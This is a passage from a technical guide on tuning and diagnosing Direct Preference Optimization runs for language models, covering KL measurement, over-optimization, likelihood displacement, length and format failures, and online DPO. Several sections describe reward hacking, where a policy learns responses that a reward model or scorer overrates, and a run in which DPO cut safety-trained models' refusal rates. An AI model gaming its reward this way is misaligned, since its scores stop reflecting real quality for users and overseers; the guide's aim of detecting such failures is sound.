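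        response = sample(policy, prompt, temperature=1.0)
        pol = token_logps(policy, prompt, response)
        ref = token_logps(reference, prompt, response)
        total += (pol - ref).sum().item()
        n_tokens += len(pol)

kl_per_response = total / len(held_out_prompts)
kl_per_token = total / n_tokens
```

A few hundred prompts are usually enough to distinguish runs that moved the policy by very different amounts, but the KL estimate is noisy when the policy is close to the reference model. One of Kruzhilov's runs had an estimate of −0.0033 per token, although true KL divergence can't be negative.

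The developer then scores each checkpoint's outputs with a judge that corrects for length, and runs benchmarks for skills the model should keep, such as mathematics or coding. The starting model needs the same tests, because several of the runs described above ended with lower scores than it had. The developer should not use validation loss to choose between betas.

Plotting quality against KL divergence puts all the runs on a common scale. If KL divergence is close to zero in every run and quality has barely changed, the learning rates are too low. If quality falls as KL divergence rises, the next runs should use a lower learning rate, a higher beta or fewer steps. If the best run is at the edge of the grid, the grid should extend further in that direction.

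When runs are too close in quality to tell apart, the one with the lowest KL divergence is the safer choice, because it has changed less of the model's behaviour outside the tests. Suppose one run wins 56% of comparisons with a KL divergence of 0.30 per token, and another wins 55% with 0.05. With 500 comparisons, the standard error of each win rate is about 2 points, so the one-point lead doesn't justify six times the KL divergence.

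The best two or three settings then need full-length runs with different random seeds. The policy can drift further from the reference model over more steps, so the setting that did best in the short runs may drift too far on the full dataset. The developer should measure KL divergence and quality again and keep the best checkpoint, even if it comes from the middle of a run.

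## Recognizing a failing DPO run

A DPO run can fail even after a careful sweep, and its training log may look healthy throughout. The log usually shows the loss, the average implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, and preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. These are all computed on responses in the dataset, not on the policy's own responses, which can get worse, run too long or lose their format.

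### Loss and accuracy improve but the outputs do not

This pattern is typical of over-optimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* by training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a loss that stops widening a pair's margin once beta times the margin reaches 1), with seven values of beta for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

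With all three losses, win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Most of the loosely constrained 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after training on a quarter of the data, and their win rates then fell as KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately. IPO's win rates fell least, and at the largest size they fell little or not at all.

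The training metrics did not show that a run was failing. For DPO and SLiC, preference accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no more useful, and its values can't be compared across betas anyway. Tang and colleagues had also found almost no relation between how well a model ranked pairs and how well it wrote. The Pythia models are small and old by current standards, but similar trends appeared with Gemma 2 2B and on Anthropic's dialogue data.

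Accuracy, like the loss in the three-response example, doesn't show whether probability is moving to responses outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated this with a small recurrent network trained on a single preference pair, after SFT on the preferred sequence. With all three losses, the network ended up giving substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

In PPO, over-optimization is often reward hacking, where the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. The KL penalty alone often fails to prevent this. But the reward model is separate from the policy, so a developer who sees poor rollouts with high scores can check them against a second reward model. The developer can then retrain or replace the faulty reward model and restart from an earlier policy.

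DPO has no separate scorer to inspect or replace, and its implicit reward can't take over that job. Averaged over the policy's own responses, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

This score therefore rises whenever the policy drifts away from the reference model, whether or not its responses improve. To confirm over-optimization, the developer has to judge samples from each checkpoint and measure the checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference model, as in the sweep over beta.

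The simplest remedy is early stopping, which requires saved checkpoints. If a run peaks a quarter of the way through its single pass and only the final model is saved, the run looks mediocre. Saving ten checkpoints during the first pass would catch that peak, and also the slightly later ones that Nguyen and colleagues found.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted a curve to the win rates. With $d$ as the square root of KL divergence and two fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it is

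$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The formula comes from earlier work on over-optimization in RLHF by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. It peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, so if $a$ is three times $b$, the best KL divergence is about 55. It fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, and fitting the curve to checkpoints from before the peak is a poor way to predict where the peak will be.

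A judge's win rate can miss damage to skills outside the preference data. In the last two passes of the long Mistral-7B run by Huang and colleagues, factual accuracy kept falling, to 42.9%, while the number of confident errors dropped from its peak to 2,137. Someone tracking only confident errors would have thought the model was recovering. Huang and colleagues also found that standard DPO lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.7% to 61.8%.

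Low-precision training can also distort the training log. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model using LoRA, with the base model's weights stored in 4-bit precision. Beta times the margin reached about 7 during training but only about 3 when Yuan measured it with the base model in 16-bit precision. A developer who trains in 4-bit precision and deploys in 16-bit should take the final measurements on the 16-bit model.

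### The preferred response becomes less likely

Likelihood displacement is visible in the log when the two implicit rewards are reported separately. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which named the phenomenon, defines it as a drop in the preferred responses' average log-probability from the start to the end of training, even though the loss has fallen.

The preferred reward can fall during training without displacement by this definition. In an experiment on models that read images, *ACPO* (2026) reports that the preferred reward under DPO rose briefly and then dropped to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. *ACPO* calls this displacement, but a reward of +2 means that the preferred responses were still more likely than under the reference model. The falling curve was a warning sign in that run, though a value below zero is a stronger one.

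Displacement can happen because a language model doesn't score each response independently. At every position it computes a hidden vector and scores each token by taking the dot product of that vector with the token's own vector. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction removes what the two words have in common, including most of their negative meaning, so a third word may align with the remaining direction better than "No" does.

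Suppose token vectors have two coordinates, the first for disagreement and the second for mildness. "No" minus "Never" is then $(2,1)-(3,-1) = (-1,2)$, a move towards milder words and away from disagreement. If training adds this difference to the hidden vector and leaves the token vectors alone, the result is

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
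| No | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never | (3, −1) | −5 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +4 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The margin has grown by 5, as DPO intended, and the model now answers "Yes".

Something similar happens in real models. Razin and colleagues trained three models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but this did no harm because the probability went to variants such as a lower-case "yes". The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the training has done.

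Rejected responses usually fall much further than preferred ones. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, explain this by taking the gradient of the loss with respect to each response's probability. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.003, the gradient for the rejected response is 100 times as large. This ratio depends on measuring in probability, because the two gradients are always equal in size with respect to log-probability. But updates to the network still affect the two responses unequally, because they change the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens most. Preferred responses that share words and patterns with rejected ones then tend to fall with them.

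Yan and colleagues found that on-policy pairs reduced the problem. They trained Baichuan2-13B on competition mathematics and had GPT-4 grade the solutions out of five. The model earned full marks on 32.2% of problems before DPO, 37.1% after DPO on its own solutions, and 26.8% after DPO on pairs from other sources. The probability of rejected responses also fell most slowly in the on-policy run.

On-policy data alone does not prevent a DPO run from failing. Razin and colleagues tried to make two safety-trained chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model they were about to train. They marked a refusal as preferred over a response that complied, and used a small reward model to choose when both responses refused or both complied. DPO instead lowered the models' refusal rates, by similar amounts on the training requests and on held-out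 requests.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Because the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. This is the "No" and "Never" problem with full responses instead of single words. The sampling caused it, because a model that usually behaves well will usually write two similar good responses. DPO on human-labelled responses from a range of other models made the preferred responses more likely and did not reduce refusals.

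There is a good reply to anyone who treats every fall as a failure. Rafailov and colleagues point out that after SFT on the preferred responses, the average log-ratio is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

Any change to the policy, even one that improves its writing, lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. In the summarization runs, win rates rose as this probability began to fall, then declined with over-optimization after it had fallen a great deal.

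The reply can explain a moderate fall after SFT on the preferred responses, but not the single-prompt results, because Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement in base models without that SFT stage. The risk also depends on the task. A request for advice has many good answers, so lost probability can easily go to another good one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that mathematics and reasoning problems have few correct responses, which makes displacement more dangerous there.

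To confirm harm, a developer can check which responses became more likely as the preferred ones became less likely. This involves taking the prompts whose preferred responses fell furthest in probability, sampling several responses to each from the reference model and the new policy, and comparing them. On tasks with clear categories, the comparison can be a count of refusals or correct answers.

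### Remedies for displacement

Removing near-identical pairs deals with the cause, but comparing their wording is a poor way to find them. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and trained models on subsets from different parts of the ranking. Edit distance did not predict displacement. A score based on the model's hidden vectors did. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of those vectors over all positions in the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

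$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

Higher scores mean more similar responses. Across subsets of 512 pairs, the higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell. In the lowest-scoring subset, it rose. Computing the scores takes one forward pass over the dataset. The raw score tends to be high when the rejected response is the longer one, so removing high-scoring pairs would leave too many with long preferred responses. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered with a length-normalized score.

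In the refusal experiment, DPO raised refusal rates when trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusals fell again. Filtering this heavily requires a large pool of pairs. For refusals, a filter that needs less computation would keep only pairs with one refusal and one response that complies, since pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher scores. The experiment didn't test this filter directly, but training on only one of those two higher-scoring kinds of pair reduced the refusal rate.

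Another common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used this for Llama 3, with $\lambda$ set to 0.2, to stabilize training and keep the preferred responses from becoming less likely.

The same value of $\lambda$ can make the SFT term nearly irrelevant or dominant, depending on whether the code averages the term over tokens. At a beta of 0.1, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the preferred response's total log-probability starts at a magnitude of 0.05. For a 200-token response, the gradient of an averaged SFT term with $\lambda$ at 0.2 has a magnitude of 0.001, and the two are equal only once the margin reaches 46. Yuan averaged the log-probabilities in both losses, with beta and $\lambda$ at 0.5, so the SFT term's gradient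 was already twice as large as the preference term's at the first step.

The evidence for the term is mixed. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more. Nguyen and colleagues compared several remedies on Llama 3.2 3B. The first two columns show win rates against the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, and the last shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

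| Method | Win rate, reward model as judge | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% |
| With an SFT term | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% |
| With a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% |
| With a stronger divergence penalty (χPO) | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% |
| With importance weights | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% |

The SFT term did not improve on DPO in any column. It also did not prevent over-optimization in a summarization test at a low beta, where χPO did better. A developer should add the term to fix a measured fall in useful responses, and still keep the best early checkpoint.

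A model can lose other abilities even when its preferred responses stay likely. In Yuan's run, the log-ratio of the preferred responses stayed within about 0.07 of zero per token, while that of the rejected ones fell to −14.2. More than 96% of the margin came from making rejected responses less likely, yet the model lost 30 points on one task. Yuan did not train a version without the SFT term, so the experiment can't show whether the drop would have been larger without it.

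Other researchers change the preference loss itself. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose divergence penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimum of that objective cuts every dataset response to at most 37% of its reference probability. Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides beta by each response's probability ratio, so beta doubles for a preferred response that falls to half its reference probability. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive benchmark results for Llama 3 8B.

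Yan and colleagues use a smaller beta for rejected responses than for preferred ones, which slows the fall in the rejected responses' likelihood. With the preferred beta at 0.1, this helped a model write poems in strict forms, but the gains became unreliable once the rejected beta went below 0.08. Using two betas also means $Z(x)$ no longer cancels, so the loss no longer follows from the RLHF objective. *ACPO* also treats the two responses differently, and it kept the preferred reward near +10 with a slightly larger gap between the rewards than DPO's. These losses are reasonable to try after filtering the data and using an earlier checkpoint, which leave the loss unchanged and are easier to interpret.

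### Responses grow longer or lose their format

These problems are easy to miss in a training log, but the developer can easily measure them by generating responses to a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint. The useful measurements are the average response length, the share of responses that reach the token limit, the share that end in repetition, and, for prompts that ask for a specific format, the share that a program can parse. The reference model's results on the same prompts are the baseline.

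Repetition at the end often points to the tokens that mark where a response stops. Meta found that training on such tokens could make Llama 3 repeat itself or stop abruptly. Its developers suspected a conflict in the loss. Both responses contain the same formatting tokens, so DPO tries to raise and lower their probabilities at the same time. They removed these tokens from the preference loss for both responses. This sketch combines that change with the SFT term:

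```
def masked_sum(logps, ids):
    keep = ~torch.isin(ids, format_ids)
    return (logps * keep).sum()

lp_w = token_logps(policy, prompt, preferred)
pol_w = masked_sum(lp_w, preferred_ids)
# compute pol_l, ref_w and ref_l with the same mask
margin = (pol_w - ref_w) - (pol_l - ref_l)
loss = -F.logsigmoid(beta * margin) - 0.2 * lp_w.mean()
```

The formatting tokens stay in the context and in the SFT term, so the model still trains on examples of how to end a response. Any stored reference log-probabilities must use the same mask.

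Meta published no comparison with and without the mask. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest test, which masked every token type that made up more than 0.2% of the text in a sample of the training responses. The roughly 50 masked types were mostly words like "the", punctuation and Markdown symbols. In one count with Llama 3's tokenizer, they also included the token that ends a response. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B.

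| Tokens masked | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (standard DPO) | 50.4% |
| 25 most frequent types | 48.2% |
| 50 most frequent types | 53.1% |
| 100 most frequent types | 42.7% |
| 50 random types | 50.2% |

The same threshold raised a Qwen model from 49.7% to 52.8%. These results support the idea that shared tokens add interference, but the benefit depends heavily on how many token types are masked. Masking half as many or twice as many did worse than masking none. Meta removed only the special formatting tokens, which is a much smaller change.

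Repetition can also mean that training has moved the model too far from the reference model. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), one version of Llama 3.3 70B collapsed after DPO at a beta of 0.05, counting upwards or repeating itself at the end of its responses. Raising beta to 0.2 prevented the collapse. The learning rate was $2\times10^{-5}$, twice what Meta used for Llama 3, so a lower one might also have worked.

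The developers of Ling, a family of large language models, found that their model did not follow formatting instructions well enough, so they added a DPO phase that masked everything except the parts of each response that concerned the format (*Every FLOP Counts*, 2025). A rejected response with sound reasoning and bad formatting then lost probability only for its formatting. Meta masked the format instead, but in both cases the loss covered only the tokens that the preference was supposed to be about.

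The developer should check whether the format has broken before changing the loss. Yuan tested the trained model on three tasks involving company filings. About two thirds of the preference pairs favoured answers of roughly 200 words over shorter, vaguer ones.

| Task | Required output | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Three fields in JSON, a structured data format | −0.6 points |
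| Tool call | A function name and its arguments in JSON | −3.5 points |
| Routing | One of five labels and nothing else | −30 points |

Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to collapse to 61.6% on an exact-match scorer. The model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", or the reverse, and a scorer that accepted both forms gave 98.8%. Routing performance did get worse, with a temporary spike in badly formatted outputs while beta times the margin was still between 1 and 3. A single test at the end would have missed the spike. Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a bare label is least like the long answers in the preference data, though three tasks are too few to establish this.

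Responses that grow longer during training are often a sign that the model has learned a bias in the labels. If raters tend to prefer longer responses, the model can easily fit the data by adding words. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length explained more of the variation in its log-ratio in weaker models and in models that stayed closer to the reference. Stopping early or raising beta may therefore not fix this problem.

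To confirm it, the developer can compare the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the data, then check whether the policy's win rate survives a length-controlled judge. If it doesn't, one option is a length penalty, which Park and colleagues introduced for DPO in 2024. Subtracting $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective changes the quantity inside the sigmoid to

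$$\beta m + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin and the bars count tokens. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer starts with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. One that is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73. Training then learns less from preferences that length could explain.

The length penalty has a poor record as a general fix. Rafailov and colleagues found that it improved win rates after correcting for length but did not stop over-optimization, and may have made it worse. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, it raised the win rate by 2 points when the reward model judged the answers, but lowered it by 13 points when GPT-4 did. Part of that drop may be due to GPT-4's frequent preference for long answers, but the two results are too far apart to rely on either alone. The Ling developers warn that length control can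 weaken training on complex problems whose good answers need to be long. Adding pairs in which the shorter response is better avoids this, because the model can then learn from the labels when extra length is useful.

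## Generating fresh pairs and combining DPO with online RL

When a fixed dataset stops helping, a developer can continue with DPO on fresh pairs instead of switching to PPO. The DPO loss accepts any pair of responses, so the policy can generate new ones during training and a scorer can rank them. DPO can also be one stage of a longer recipe, followed by online reinforcement learning (RL).

### From a fixed dataset to online DPO

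The main choice is how often the generator, the copy of the model that writes responses, receives the policy's latest weights. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this with $s$, the number of updates between synchronizations.

| Version | When the generator gets new weights |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Never, once training has started |
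| Iterative DPO | After each full pass through the prompts |
| Semi-online DPO | Every $s$ updates, often many times per pass |
| Online DPO | After every update ($s = 1$) |

Apart from the timing, the procedure is the same in the last three rows. This sketch leaves out batching:

```
for step, prompts in enumerate(prompt_batches):
    if step % s == 0:
        generator.load_weights(policy)        # synchronize
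    pairs = []
    for prompt in prompts:
        responses = [sample(generator, prompt) for _ in range(K)]
        scores = [score(prompt, r) for r in responses]
        if max(scores) > min(scores):         # skip ties
            best = responses[scores.index(max(scores))]
            worst = responses[scores.index(min(scores))]
            pairs.append((prompt, best, worst))
    dpo_update(policy, reference, pairs)
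```

The scorer can be a reward model, a language model acting as a judge, or a program that checks answers. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* describes how a developer who has only an offline preference dataset can fit a preference model to it and use that model to label the new responses.

Online DPO therefore needs PPO's scorer, inference engine and copying of weights, but not its value model, advantage estimates or clipping. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* accordingly places online DPO between offline DPO and PPO in complexity. By the earlier byte counts, online DPO with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size takes 140 GB before activations and generation, compared with 126 GB for offline DPO and 252 GB for PPO. The developer can no longer compute all the reference log-probabilities before training,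 because the responses are generated during training.

A larger $s$ makes generation easier to run efficiently. The generator's weights don't change between synchronizations, so it can answer all the prompts for the next $s$ updates in parallel. If $s$ is 100 and each update uses 64 prompts, that is 6,400 prompts.

### How fresh the pairs need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta compared these versions of DPO with GRPO, starting every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, they used about 260,000 problems with known answers. A program checked each solution, and for DPO they paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. They skipped any problem whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect. The table gives accuracy averaged over 50 solutions per problem.

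| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500. The scores in the last four rows are too close to rank because the standard errors on Math500 exceed one point. Synchronizing every 100 updates therefore worked about as well as synchronizing after each one.

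The other task was answering ordinary user requests, using 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, a public reward model, scored the responses, and DPO trained on the best and worst responses to each prompt. The paper's main results table appears to have two column labels swapped, so the labels here follow a later table that repeats some of the scores.

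| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7% | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

The AlpacaEval columns show length-controlled win rates. Online DPO beat GRPO by 8 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge, but GRPO was ahead by 4 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of user requests. Offline DPO trailed both by a wide margin in every column.

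Drift during training probably caused the offline deficit. In the offline runs, the generator kept the starting model's weights throughout training, so the pairs came from the starting model itself. That rules out source shift, and every method used the same scorer. Overtraining probably doesn't explain the chat results either, because Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best length-normalized reward on held-out prompts.

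The mathematics comparison is complicated by a difference in reference models. The online and semi-online versions updated the reference model together with the generator, which let the policy move further, while the offline version kept the original reference. But in the chat runs, every DPO version kept the original reference, and the offline deficit was even larger.

The number of updates is a poor guide to how stale the pairs are. In mathematics, 100 updates covered about a fortieth of the problems, while in chat they made about three passes through the same 1,000 prompts, a setting that Lanchantin and colleagues found too unstable to use. A developer choosing $s$ would do better to measure the KL divergence between the policy and the generator, and synchronize them before it grows large. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling of online data did no harm.

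Using more of the generated responses, by pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one, hardly changed DPO's performance, and adding GRPO's loss to this variant made no substantial difference either. An SFT term on the preferred response also brought no benefit in mathematics, where the probability of preferred responses had not fallen much. However, *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which rebuilds its pairs before each round of training, reports that DPO with the SFT term beat plain DPO. The term is easy enough to test in each project.

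### Keeping online DPO stable

DPO can still be unstable when trained on fresh data. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw training diverge suddenly, and they reduced this instability by raising AdamW's constant $\epsilon$ from its usual $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ in the mathematics runs. With a tiny $\epsilon$, AdamW takes steps of nearly constant size even where the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise.

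The larger constant also makes step size depend on beta over a wider range of values, because AdamW cancels beta's effect on step size only when beta is above a threshold that grows in proportion to $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at $10^{-4}$, Kruzhilov's estimates of that threshold would rise to about 0.007 for Qwen3-4B and 0.1 for Mamba-2. A developer who copies this fix will probably need to retune the learning rate whenever beta changes.

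Online DPO on mathematics could also collapse into very short answers. At the start of training, the model's shorter solutions were more often correct than its longer ones, so the pairs favored short answers. In unstable runs, answers kept getting shorter until accuracy fell. Updating the reference model at each synchronization reduced this risk. Responses slowly grew longer in the stable runs.

The policy's next-token distribution also became much less varied during online training on mathematics, with both DPO and GRPO. The chat runs lost less variety. This loss can limit further learning, since a policy that always writes the same solution gives the scorer nothing to compare. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a reward for variety to the loss function, but it did not reliably keep variety steady.

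### Why later pairs can teach more

Suppose the starting model writes an excellent response to a prompt with probability $p = 0.01$ and an ordinary one otherwise. A random pair of its responses then contains one of each with probability $2p(1-p)$, or about 2%.

| Share of excellent responses | Useful contrasts in 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20 |
| 10% | 180 |
| 50% | 500 |

An offline run that reuses its first 1,000 pairs trains on the same 20 contrasts in every pass. If a first round of training raises the share to 10%, the next 1,000 pairs from the new policy contain 180 contrasts.

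Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a theorem based on this idea. They measure coverage with a number $C$, which compares how much responses vary under the target policy and under the policy that generates the data. A $C$ of 400 means that some feature of the responses has up to 400 times as much variance under the target policy. That feature is then nearly constant in the data, so preference labels provide little information about it.

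In their analysis, each round of on-policy DPO brings the policy closer to the target, which lowers $C$ for the next round. To bring the policy's parameters within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target's from a starting distance of at most $R$, the number of pairs grows as

$$\text{offline: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: } \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

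With $C$ at 400, $R$ at 3 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, offline DPO needs 40,000 pairs and on-policy DPO about 1,360, ignoring constants. Poor coverage makes every pair less useful in offline training, but in on-policy training it mainly affects pairs from the early rounds.

The constants can be large, and the offline figure applies to the worst possible starting model. The theorem also assumes that the policy adjusts the starting model through a fixed list of features, that it can represent the target exactly, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. Each round needs a batch of at least roughly $C$ pairs and trains the policy to the optimum on that batch, which is closer to iterative DPO than to synchronizing after every update. Under a slightly stronger assumption, the best schedule uses large batches early, while coverage is poor, and again at the end, when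 precision matters.

The summarization experiment fits the theory. Kim and colleagues had Pythia-1.4B write two summaries of each Reddit post, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one. On-policy DPO generated new pairs this way in each of five rounds. The off-policy baseline trained for five passes on the first round's pairs, so both versions began with the same data. Over five repetitions, the on-policy version kept gaining in reward and in win rate against the SFT model, while the baseline levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

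The on-policy version also had five times as many distinct pairs, which may explain part of its lead. A baseline with five sets of pairs drawn from the starting model would have separated the effect of quantity from that of freshness. Coverage can't fully explain the online advantage, because Tang and colleagues' shuffled runs used exactly the pairs from the online run and still did worse on most datasets.

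On-policy DPO's advantage was smaller in chat. Llama 3 8B Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Off-policy DPO raised this to 41.3% after three passes, while three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. Kim and colleagues also trained the policy to match the reward model's score differences instead of its yes-or-no labels, which in theory needs fewer samples because it removes the randomness of the labels. That version reached 44.0%, so the theoretical advantage did not appear in the results.

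Kim and colleagues advise against using the previous round's policy as the reference, which is what helped Lanchantin and colleagues in mathematics. The closed-form solution explains their concern. Each round multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so if the reference moves along with the policy, the target after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

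Five rounds at a beta of 0.1 have the same target policy as one round at 0.02, and further rounds push all the probability towards the highest-scoring response. In the paper's chat experiment, a method that moves the reference this way peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five, but a drop that small is weak evidence that the extra rounds did harm.

The two recommendations suit different scorers. When a program checks the final answer, the developer mostly wants to push hard towards a reward of 1, and stability is the bigger worry. A learned reward model is wrong about some responses, so keeping the original reference is safer. If the developer does update the reference, beta limits the drift in each round but not the total drift.

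### Over-optimizing the scorer

Offline DPO can overfit its labels, but unlike online DPO and PPO, it can't search for new responses that exploit the labeller's errors. Even in Kim and colleagues' theory, training with a flawed scorer converges to the scorer's preferences instead of the true ones.

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one makes the policy more likely to learn from scoring errors. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. On average, error then accounts for half of the score gap between the two responses. If training makes the policy's responses more alike, so that the spread in quality halves but the spread in errors stays the same, error accounts for 80% of the gap. Systematic errors are worse because they push the policy in the same direction every round.

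Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer in their chat runs because the reward model gave long ones higher scores. They divided rewards by length when choosing a checkpoint, which avoids the worst checkpoints but does not change the training signal.

The same runs damaged other skills. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, though ordinary forgetting may account for much of that drop. With GPT-4o judging, the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval by 62.8% to 43.5%, but lost on Arena-Hard by 50.4 to 56.4 and was 32 points behind on Math500. This comparison suggests, more strongly than the Math500 drop does, that part of the AlpacaEval gain reflects a style that both the reward model and the judge score highly.

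Mixing rewards helped Lanchantin and colleagues train one model for both chat and mathematics. Trained on both kinds of prompts together, with a separate scorer for each, the model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval, close to or better than the two specialized models. When they trained on one task after the other, the order mattered. Chat training after mathematics cut Math500 accuracy to 33.3%, while mathematics training after chat resulted in 54.7% on Math500 and 71.9% on AlpacaEval.

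Training can have side effects that the scorer doesn't check for. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* uses the model's own judgements to build its pairs. After training, some models answered as if they were one of the people in the user's story and described their own hurt feelings. A further step, also based on the model's own judgements, fixed this, but only after someone had read the outputs and noticed the problem.

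The minimum precaution is to evaluate with something other than the training scorer. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), for instance, uses one language model to label the pairs for online DPO and a different one to judge the results. If the training scorer's rewards keep rising while the second judge's ratings stop improving, training should stop or the scorer should be retrained on recent responses.

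### DPO before online RL in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 instead uses DPO to import skills from other models. Its reasoning models go through SFT, then offline DPO on pairs from a strong and a weak Qwen3 model, then RL with a method based on GRPO. The RL stage trains on the policy's own responses and scores them with answer checks for mathematics, tests for code, programs that check whether instructions were followed, and a language model judge for chat.

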